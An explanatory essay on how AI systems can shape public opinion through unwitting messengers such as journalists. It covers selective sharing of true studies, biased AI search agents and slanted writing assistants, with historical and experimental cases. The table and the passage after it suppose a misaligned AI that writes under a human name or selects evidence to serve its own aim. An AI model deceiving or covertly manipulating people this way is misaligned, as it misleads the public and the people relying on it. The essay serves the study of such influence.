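# AI influence on public opinion through people who do not know they carry it

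## What an unwitting intermediary is, and how influence passes through one

An unwitting intermediary is a person who passes on a claim, argument or story to people who trust them, without knowing that an AI system shaped it, that it leans to one side, or who is behind it. The person may be a journalist, an expert on television, an official, a popular video-maker or somebody writing to a local paper. Intelligence services worked through such people long before computers could generate text. People the public listens to now use AI systems to find sources, summarise documents and draft text, so anything that biases an AI's output can also influence readers who never use one.

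Suppose a newspaper columnist is writing about a plan to charge drivers for entering the centre of her city. She asks an AI research assistant how such charges affect shops, and it returns six real studies, accurately summarised, all of which found that shops lost trade. It leaves out nine studies of the same quality that found no loss. The columnist reads the six, finds them sound, and writes that the charge will hurt the high street, which she sincerely believes. Forty thousand people read the column, and some of them change their minds because they have trusted her for years and can see that she researched the subject.

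This chain has four parts. The first is the source of the aim, which is whoever or whatever makes one conclusion preferable to another. In the example, it might be a retailers' lobby. The AI turns that preference into a choice of evidence or words. The messenger judges the material, adopts it, rewrites it and puts her name to it. The audience then weighs the claim along with what it knows about her.

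Influence can fail at any of these points. A columnist who knew the research would notice the nine missing studies at once, and a reader whose own street did well under a similar charge may dismiss the column. When the influence does get through, the reader receives the conclusion and the evidence but doesn't learn that somebody or something selected that evidence. A sceptical reader who looks up all six studies will find that the columnist reported them correctly.

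The attraction for a sender is partly arithmetical. If one columnist in ten adopts a slanted briefing, then sending it to ten columnists yields, on average, one column and forty thousand readers. Reaching the same number directly would take forty thousand messages, each from a stranger. (These figures are invented, like the columnist.)

### What the messenger does not know, and where the slant comes from

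"Unwitting" covers several gaps in a messenger's knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. She may not know that an AI was involved, as when a briefing arrives under a human researcher's name. She may know that she is using an AI but not that its output is slanted. Or she may see the slant clearly but be wrong about who is behind it, like the researchers at a Latin American think tank who did not know who ran the organization.

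The slant can come from a human operator, the person or organisation that directs an influence effort. It can also come from how a developer designed or trained the system, whether or not the developer meant to affect opinion. For example, a tool that ranks studies by how often other authors cite them may favour whichever view a field held first. The slant could also come from the AI itself if it is misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The idea that a misaligned system might influence public opinion through other people rests mainly on argument so far.

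The table crosses the gaps in the columnist's knowledge with the sources of the slant.

| Source of the slant | She does not know an AI was involved | She does not know the output leans | She does not know who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | A "researcher" emails her the six studies; the operator's software wrote the email | She uses an assistant that a lobby has secretly set up to favour its side | She knows the briefing is partisan but takes a front organisation for a residents' group |
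| Developer's design or training | A colleague passes on an assistant's summary as his own notes | She takes the assistant's ranking of studies for the balance of research | She notices the lean and blames her own wording of the question |
| An aim of the AI's own | An AI agent writes to her under a human name | She takes a selection that serves the system's aim for a neutral search | She notices the lean and blames the developer |

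All three cases in the middle column look the same to the columnist, who sees six accurate summaries on a screen, but they call for different remedies. Exposure may stop a lobby, and retraining may correct an accidental bias, but a system with an aim of its own has no paymaster to expose, and its developer may not know about the aim either.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair means or unfair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the word in this broad sense. Rational persuasion is the kind that works through reasons and evidence. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), it relies on open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny.

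Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* defines manipulative AI output by three conditions. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. It must work by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in a way likely to damage the person's own decision-making. The paper acknowledges that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw in practice, because many conversations contain some of each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats deception as the special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

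That last definition does not require a false statement. The columnist's readers wrongly believe that research as a whole finds harm to shops, even though every sentence they read was true. If a lobby arranged the selection to produce that belief, it deceived them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) observes that purely informational advertising, and even nutrition labels on food, might manipulate through the choice of which facts to present. Scrutiny offers little protection against this because readers can only scrutinise what is on the page.

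The columnist can influence her readers without manipulating them. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) collects definitions in which both rational persuasion and manipulation are intentional, and a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in another person's decision-making. The columnist does intend to influence her readers, but she does it openly and with reasons that convince her. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. By that standard, a sincere messenger cannot be a manipulator, even if the message is badly misleading.

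Other accounts are stricter. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether his method of influence shows people real reasons for what he wants them to think. Marcia Baron likewise thinks that wanting a result and being reckless about the means can be enough. The columnist would come close to this if she pasted in the six studies because they suited her deadline, but not if she read them, asked the assistant for contrary findings and received none. Her innocence therefore depends on some ordinary care as well as sincerity, and how much care is reasonable depends on how easily she could have found the missing studies.

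Any manipulation is done by someone further up the chain. Alan Strudler, in a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, describes manipulation as changing behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". His description suggests a rough test for this case, which is whether the argument would still persuade the columnist or her readers if they learned that a retailers' lobby had configured the assistant. If it would, the concealment contributed little. If it wouldn't, the argument's influence depended on the concealment, and the lobby manipulated the readers through a writer who was honest with them.

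The philosopher Joel Rudinow invented a similar case in 1978. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and sincerely reports a suicidal patient. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in with a request for admission. The officer has manipulated nobody, but the man has used his report to get admitted. Newspaper readers are in a worse position than the psychiatrist, because they usually believe what the intermediary tells them.

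When there is no operator, it is hard to say who the manipulator is. An algorithm that tries many kinds of content and keeps whatever changes behaviour may settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative in a person, though nobody chose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses: drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that such systems manipulate, allow that they manipulate in a looser sense, or hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care. The answer matters for blame and law, but it matters less to the reader of the column, whose picture of the research is equally lopsided either way.

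### Messengers before AI

Social scientists found long ago that influence reaches the public through other people. In the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed that ideas pass from the mass media to "opinion leaders", and from them to the wider public. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld elaborated this "two-step flow of communication" in 1955. An opinion leader, in their sense, is someone who follows the media more closely than the people around them and passes on an interpretation along with the facts, whether or not they hold any office. Later researchers found the personal influence of such leaders difficult to measure, and replaced the two steps with a multi-step flow in which leaders also draw on one another and on several kinds of source. They kept the central claim that a message that convinces the right few people will reach more people than its sender could alone.

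*Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, a 2023 forum post, argues that propagandists should care less about counting converts than about producing "human conduits", people who take a message to heart and repeat it to friends. The post argues that friends trust these people more than they trust a poster or a broadcast, and that clever conduits also improve the message as they repeat it. It also suggests that AI might identify the people best able to do this. The post offers no measurements, and its suggestion about AI is conjecture.

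Soviet intelligence applied the same insight in its "active measures", covert political work abroad that included planting stories in the press. Wanless and Walters (2020), in *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine*, recount how the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to blame the United States for AIDS. It placed the story in a small Indian publication, The Patriot, in 1983. Soviet news outlets waited until 1985 to report it, and the story spread quickly over the next few years. Such "information laundering" can work even if the first paper's editor knows the source, as long as later journalists find the claim in print and take the paper for its origin. KGB officers also cultivated reporters, who sometimes unknowingly helped launch fake or leaked stories. At other times, journalists received documents in the post with no sender's name.

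American practice was fairly similar. In 1976 the U.S. Senate's Church Committee reported that the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books before the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. Usually the author did not know about the subsidy. The committee also found that the agency was using several hundred American academics, some of whom occasionally wrote propaganda for use abroad, and several dozen more for minor tasks "in an unwitting manner". It recommended that the CIA tell academics, and the heads of their institutions, when it was using them.

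Intelligence officers call a person witting if he knows whom he is working for and unwitting if he does not. In 1961 the head of the CIA's propaganda unit praised direct contact with an author because it let the agency explain its intentions, supply material and check the manuscript at every stage. An author who works this way could reveal the agency's role. Using an unwitting author avoids that risk, and he writes with real conviction, but the sponsor has to find someone who would have written something useful anyway. An AI writing assistant could in principle ease this trade-off, because it can supply material and revise the manuscript at every stage without the author knowing about a sponsor.

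How hard it is to keep a person unwitting depends on what he has to believe. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, an article on agents who deal with two services at once, calls the unwitting double agent "an extremely rare bird", since it takes great skill to persuade an agent that he is serving the side he is damaging. A writer whose book was subsidised had to believe only that his publisher was an ordinary one. Even a capable person who suspects something can reach the wrong conclusion. The U.S. Senate committee heard that the CIA once let tax inspectors audit Air America, an airline it secretly owned, without telling them who owned it. The young man in charge of the audit noticed something odd about the company and decided that the money was Rockefeller's.

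Some people are partly aware that they carry influence. New Lines Magazine's *You Don't Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence* describes "confidential contacts", among them reporters, who have no secrets to hand over and whom Russian officers can meet openly. Occasionally an officer asks such a contact to nudge opinion at home, which makes it hard to tell an unwitting informant from an agent. People whose honest opinions happen to suit a foreign government can also be wrongly labelled its agents. Wanless and Walters point out that when Western activists, academics and politicians criticised the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, Russian operators mostly amplified existing criticism rather than orchestrating it.

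According to the same article, operators seek out journalists for several reasons. People trust those who resemble them or seem to have standing, and a reporter already has an audience, which saves the operator from building one. Many freelancers also need the work. In 2020 a supposed non-profit news site called Peace Data offered writers up to $250 an article and encouraged them to write about their own countries. On 1 September more than twenty journalists learned that they had been working for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had interfered in the American election of 2016. Laura Walters, who co-wrote the article cited here, was one of them. AI played a small part in the scheme, generating the faces on the editors' profiles. People wrote the articles without knowing who was paying them.

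The case is weak evidence about public opinion. Only 14,000 people followed any of the accounts that the platforms suspended, and of the 323 articles whose circulation could be checked, 96 per cent drew fewer than a hundred shares on social media. But it shows that an operator could recruit sincere writers cheaply and without prior contact. Ben Nimmo, an analyst of influence operations, argues that a prominent messenger can bring such an obscure campaign to wider attention. The editors of Peace Data evidently thought so too, since they urged their writers to get their pieces republished by any mainstream outlet where they had a connection.

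## How a selection of true evidence can mislead an honest messenger

The six studies of driving charges that the columnist received were curated evidence, meaning evidence chosen because it favours one conclusion, even if every item is true.

Selected evidence can mislead because research on most practical questions gives mixed results. Even when a policy works, a few studies will suggest by chance that it doesn't. A sender who has all the studies can pass on only those few. The messenger assumes that these studies resemble the ones she hasn't seen, reasons correctly from them and reaches a false conclusion.

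### Three studies out of twenty

Suppose her next column is about a training course for unemployed people. In truth, 60 per cent of those who take it find work within a year, but she starts out thinking the figure is equally likely to be 60 or 40 per cent. Researchers have published twenty studies, each following ten people.

The course succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but in a study of ten people, the probability that four or fewer are in work is 0.166. About three of the twenty studies will therefore make the course look bad. A lobby that wants to end the course's funding sends her those three. For simplicity, suppose that exactly four people were in work in each study, the mildest result that counts against the course.

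A result of four successes and six failures in one such study is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25, times as probable if the true rate is 40 per cent as if it is 60 per cent. Because the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, so three of them favour the false hypothesis by 2.25³, or about 11 to 1. Her belief in it rises from 50 per cent to 92 per cent.

The full record would have led her to the opposite conclusion. Twenty studies of ten people should find about 120 successes and 80 failures. Each of the 40 extra successes multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.5, so the whole record favours the truth by 1.5 to the power 40, or about 11 million to 1.

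### A propagandist among scientists

The American tobacco industry used this method on a large scale. In 1954 a research committee set up by the cigarette companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls the promotion of convenient independent research "selective sharing" and uses a computer model to find out when it works.

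The scientists in the model choose between two options. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in B, tries the option they prefer a fixed number of times, and shares the results with some or all of the others. They then update their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, which the training course calculations also use. A run ends when every scientist is almost certain that B is better, or when all of them have given up on B and so learn nothing more about it.

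Policymakers in the model do no research. They begin by doubting B, listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs on whatever evidence reaches them. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to every policymaker only those that make B look worse than A. He invents nothing and doesn't interfere with the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues ran the model a thousand times for each combination of settings. In runs where the scientists found the right answer, the policymakers still became almost certain of the wrong one under many settings.

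Small studies help the propagandist a great deal. If two teams had each followed a hundred trainees, instead of twenty teams following ten, each team would have had only about one chance in sixty of finding fewer than fifty in work, so the lobby would usually have had nothing to send. A small difference between the options also helps the propagandist, because chance then produces more misleading results.

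The propagandist often benefits when more scientists study the question. A policymaker who has time to listen to five scientists still hears from five when the field grows from ten to fifty, but the propagandist has five times as many studies to pick from. Policymakers who listen to a larger share of the field are harder to deceive.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest as a tug of war. If B(t) is a policymaker's confidence in the better option after round t, then on average

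B(t+1) = S × P × B(t)

where S is the pull of the scientists she listens to, which is always above 1, and P is the propagandist's pull, which is always below 1. When S × P is above 1, the propagandist only delays her. When it is below 1, her confidence falls with each round, and a long scientific debate does harm. Earlier work with such models had found that scientists who take longer to agree are often more likely to get the answer right. With a propagandist present, the same delay can leave the public worse informed.

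A propagandist with money can also run his own studies and publish only the ones that suit him. His best strategy is to split his budget among the smallest studies he can get away with. But forwarding other people's work costs less, carries less risk of exposure and is often more effective. He can get more results to forward by paying honest researchers whose subject suits him. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer and so gave the industry another cause to point to.

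Journalists can have a similar effect without intending it. From 1949 to 1987, the American broadcasting regulator required stations to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. In a version of the model without a propagandist, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side every round, repeating an old result if a side had nothing new. The policymakers' beliefs still moved towards the truth, but they were never more accurate than when the journalist reported two results at random, and they often improved much more slowly.

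The training course shows why. The average study that favours it finds 7 people in 10 in work, and the average study that counts against it finds 3.6 in 10. One of each multiplies the odds on the truth by about 1.5, whereas two ordinary studies, each finding 6 in 10 in work, would multiply them by about 5.

### What changes if she knows about the selection

The policymakers in this model never ask why everything the propagandist sends supports the same conclusion. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1981 what should happen when people do ask. In their theory, a seller can keep quiet about the quality of his goods but can't lie about it. Buyers who know this assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so the seller with the best goods discloses their quality. The seller with the next best must then do the same, or buyers will group him with the sellers below him,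 and so on until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to disclose.

Economists call this result unravelling, and it depends on buyers knowing what a seller could have disclosed. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that unravelling may not force AI developers to disclose, because they can attract users with signs of trustworthiness instead of information that makes answers easier to check.

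The columnist could reason like one of these buyers if she knew that twenty studies existed and that the lobby forwards every study with four successes or fewer. She could then infer from the same three summaries that each of the other seventeen studies found at least five successes. A result of five or more has a probability of 0.834 if the course succeeds 60 per cent of the time and 0.367 if it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so each missing study favours the true rate, 60 per cent, by a factor of 2.27. Together, the seventeen favour it by more than a million to 1. After she allows for the three studies she received, which point the other way, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the course works.

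Readers who know that evidence has been selected can still be influenced by it. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion as a model of how an informed sender can disclose information strategically to influence a receiver's beliefs and actions. In their best-known example, a judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses a method of investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, and he tells her so. Out of a hundred defendants, the method incriminates thirty who are guilty and thirty who are innocent, and the judge convicts all sixty.

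The prosecutor has influenced the judge's decisions, but her beliefs are accurate. She thinks sixty of the hundred defendants each have a 50 per cent chance of being guilty and the other forty have none, which averages to the 30 per cent she began with. A receiver who understands how the sender selects evidence can't be misled on average. The columnist doesn't know how her studies were selected, so a lobby could turn her against the course, whether or not it works, by sending her the unfavourable ones.

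Other information can still counter the lobby's evidence, even if she suspects nothing. A typical study from an independent source, with six successes in ten, exactly cancels one of the lobby's, so three of them would bring her back to even odds. Experience of similar courses also helps. If she knew that nineteen in twenty such courses succeed at the higher rate, the lobby's three studies would raise her belief in the false hypothesis only from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent.

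A rival sender could help her more than either. Suppose the charity running the course forwards every study with six or more successes. Between them, the charity and the lobby would then have sent her everything except the studies that found exactly five, which favour neither hypothesis, so she would reach the right answer even though both sources are biased. This works only if the rival has the studies and can reach her. Confirmation from colleagues adds little evidence if they have all asked the same assistant.

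### True stories and false impressions

The best human evidence comes from news about vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links by combining experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning. It compares posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that still encouraged doubt about COVID-19 vaccines.

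Flagged posts did more damage per view, but comparatively few people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that unflagged content had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. One accurate Chicago Tribune story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that health officials were investigating. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, more than 50 million Facebook users viewed the story, and it drew over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

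Someone who sees only that headline learns of one death but not how many healthy people die in a typical two weeks, with or without a vaccine. The columnist in the previous example needed the same base rate. The 46-fold difference is an estimate of influence on people's intentions, not a count of refusals. The research also doesn't suggest that anyone planned the effect. A newspaper has its own reasons to report an unusual death, and the report can still mislead readers about how common such deaths are.

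Partisan publishers also use respectable reporting to lend a reporter's credibility to conclusions she never drew. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 of the most popular junk-news stories that British Facebook pages shared during three weeks of the campaign. Nearly all spun reports from more established outlets, often distorting or exaggerating them, and few relied on wholly invented facts. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used software to trace stories between websites, and identified the Daily Mail's site as a common source of stories for both reliable and unreliable sites.

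An experiment with a chatbot suggests that mostly true statements can strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group, they also told it to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

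A rule against lying therefore removed most of the effect but left some, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. Some of the remaining effect may come from the roughly 6 per cent of the model's claims that an automated fact-check still rated false. The participants also knew they were talking to an AI, unlike the readers of a column.

### What AI research tools find and leave out

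An AI tool can return a lopsided sample of evidence even without a lobby behind it. A deep research agent, for example, runs a series of searches, decides which documents to open and writes a report with citations. If the first document it opens supports a claim, it may search for more support and stop before it finds any opposing evidence, so the report can be one-sided even if every citation is correct.

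In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a publicly available agent a fixed set of documents on each of 36 debate questions, so they knew whether each full set leaned for, against or neither way. Taken together, the first two documents the agent opened leaned differently from the full set 49 per cent of the time. Small differences at the start also grew. The researchers ran pairs of runs that began with the same query but ranked the documents in opposite orders, and by the fourth search 64 per cent of the pairs were using different queries.

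A search that covers only two documents is very short, and longer searches do better. On 200 questions drawn from medical reviews, the average gap between the studies two other models had read and the full set was about half as large after the fourth search as after the first.

The user's own opinion can bias a search too. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. When the user offered a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.5 and 41 percentage points less likely to find any evidence against that answer, and their accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

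Some of the fall may occur simply because a search for the suggested name returns pages that contain it. But a columnist who already suspects that driving charges hurt shops could get the same result by mentioning this to such a tool. Three other models usually found and opened the contrary evidence but still gave more wrong answers.

The order of the search results also mattered. When Xiao and Yu placed a misleading document above a correct one instead of below it, nine of the ten models became more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. When they supplied all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The documents were only a sentence or two long, so the effects may differ in size in real research.

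Audits of commercial products identify the cause less precisely. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to public AI search and research tools in August 2025, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Among the research modes, the share of one-sided answers ran from 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 to 94.8 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. Many of the questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The audit also measured the text of the answers, not the balance of the sources behind them.

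Evidence from health questions is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that a false assumption in the user's question often outweighed the helpful documents a model had retrieved. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no such bias for questions about pregnancy and baby care after controlling for topic and question type.

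*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested twelve models as search agents and found that they favoured certain sources even when items from other sources met the user's requirements equally well. Telling the agents to reconsider their assumptions about sources reduced this preference.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that a public AI service in Iceland had written after searching the web. None cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. This doesn't establish that the answers leaned politically, but a journalist who relied on them would have had no sign that the country's main newsroom was missing. Ordinary search engines are selective too, showing news mostly from a small number of popular outlets, according to the review of earlier work in *News Source Citing Patterns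 in AI Search Systems* (2025).

Asking for the other side doesn't always work as a precaution. In exploratory tests, Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their own leading hypothesis. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate.

A second AI asked to check the first can also be misled by true fragments. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave AI agents selections of truthful posts that hinted at rumours without establishing them. Twelve of fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time, and acceptance stayed above half when several agents voted or another model reviewed their reasoning. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of a terrorist attack and later reported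 his death. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, although none of the posts gave the order in which people died.

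## What changes when people write their opinions with AI

Suppose the columnist has a fair set of studies and a view of her own, and she asks an AI assistant to help her write the column. This is AI-mediated communication, in which an AI drafts, edits, summarises or explains a message between people. She knows she is using AI, but she may not notice how it affects her argument, her own opinion and how she comes across to readers. This is the best-measured case of an AI shaping what a person tells others, because researchers can compare writing done with and without the assistant.

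### Writing with a slanted assistant

Earlier studies had found that biased text suggestions could change what people wrote in restaurant reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change people's opinions on a public question. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. For half of these writers, the software gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word or keep typing.

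Judges then rated every sentence. Writers whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side. Haste explains part of the difference, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, still shifted about two-thirds as much as the average writer.

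The writers' own opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. Few writers noticed the slant, especially when they agreed with it. Only 10 per cent noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own view, against 30 per cent when they contradicted it.

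Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the content of the arguments can't account for the whole effect.

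About 30 per cent of the writers accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci is a little more cautious, saying that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions.

The other experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded everyone's opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how far each person moved. People who wrote with slanted suggestions from the AI assistant moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not shift. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, and telling others about it immediately afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

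In all these experiments the researchers chose the slant, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made theirs strong to find out what was possible. The results don't show that any commercial assistant is slanted or that anyone has tried to slant one. They also don't show how long a changed opinion lasts, because both teams measured only short-term effects.

### Judging suggestions instead of forming ideas

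In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted AI assistant, to find out how its suggestions get into a writer's argument. They replayed each writing session on screen and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking.

People normally begin an opinion piece by searching their memory for something to say. These writers started that way, but when they paused for a second or two, a suggestion appeared, and they stopped thinking and read it. They usually kept it if they agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to write. Afterwards they made the text their own by changing a few words or adding an example from their lives, but they tended to leave the underlying idea alone. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because writers judge ideas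 from outside instead of forming their own.

One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong". A lobby relies on the same reaction when it forwards only the studies that support its position. A participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful tone argued against its suggestions, but still ended up discussing the topics it had raised.

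Most of the writers still felt in control, since they could reject or rewrite anything the assistant suggested. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but did not mind, because it would have been easy to take the words back. Their control over the text did not extend to which ideas the assistant offered them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures come from the same writers as the earlier results. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Those who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had nearly four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

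These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued the writer's own text, so somebody who had already mentioned cyberbullying was more likely to see a suggestion about it. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the assistants were assigned at random. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about making connections around the world.

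How much text the AI supplies also seems to matter. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's answers to analysis and synthesis exercises came to resemble an AI's suggestion in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, though not consistently in meaning. The resemblance was greatest when the AI offered a complete answer instead of an outline.

### Ordinary assistants

Most people who write with AI use assistants that nobody has told to argue for one side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied three such assistants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). These were versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT widely available in June 2025. Across five studies, the researchers recruited people living in the UK, including 2,939 writers, 11,091 readers who rated the writing, and another 8,798 readers for tests of trust and persuasion.

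In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the list or the finished text. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view.

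Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually lightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Saving effort is unlikely to explain the preference, because they had already written their own version.

Readers who didn't know AI was involved then rated both versions. The main analysis left out the 16 per cent of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since people would be unlikely to send an AI version they liked less. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme. Readers also thought these writers were more optimistic, less angry and much better educated.

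Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This suggests the AI did more than help people say what they meant. AI assistance also made writers harder to tell apart. People whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure of themselves gained only 2.6. Readers can take a hesitant tone as a reason to be careful with a claim, and the AI removed much of that hesitancy.

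The distortion was smaller when writers wrote more of the text themselves. It averaged 10.5 points across twenty scales when the AI was given only the numerical rating, and 4.8 when it rewrote a complete paragraph. The three models distorted the writing by almost the same amount on average, though later models may differ.

Directional bias is a consistent shift towards one side of an issue when an AI edits a text. An assistant can exaggerate everybody's position without having this bias. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the distortions arise because developers train models to produce text that human raters like, and raters may like text that sounds confident and well informed. Their studies didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the distortions could arise without anyone intending to influence people's politics.

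### Warnings, instructions and a filter

The writers welcomed some of these changes and disliked others. They rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing clearer, and how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme. The average ratings were 81 and 35 out of 100, respectively, even though the writers had approved paragraphs that made their views seem more extreme.

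Perhaps the writers hadn't noticed. To test this, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 more writers and showed most of them a notice, once before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between versions. Some notices warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers seem less open to changing their minds, others mentioned only improvements such as clarity, and some listed both. None had a detectable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Each notice went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

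Williams-Ceci's warnings also failed, though they were meant to protect writers' opinions rather than the accuracy of what they sent. A writer can't tell from a general warning which sentence has gone too far. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* tried a more specific aid, a live display of how closely a person's text resembled the AI's suggestion. Participants in a think-aloud study used it to decide when to rephrase and how much influence to allow. The study shows that people found the display usable, but not that it protected their opinions.

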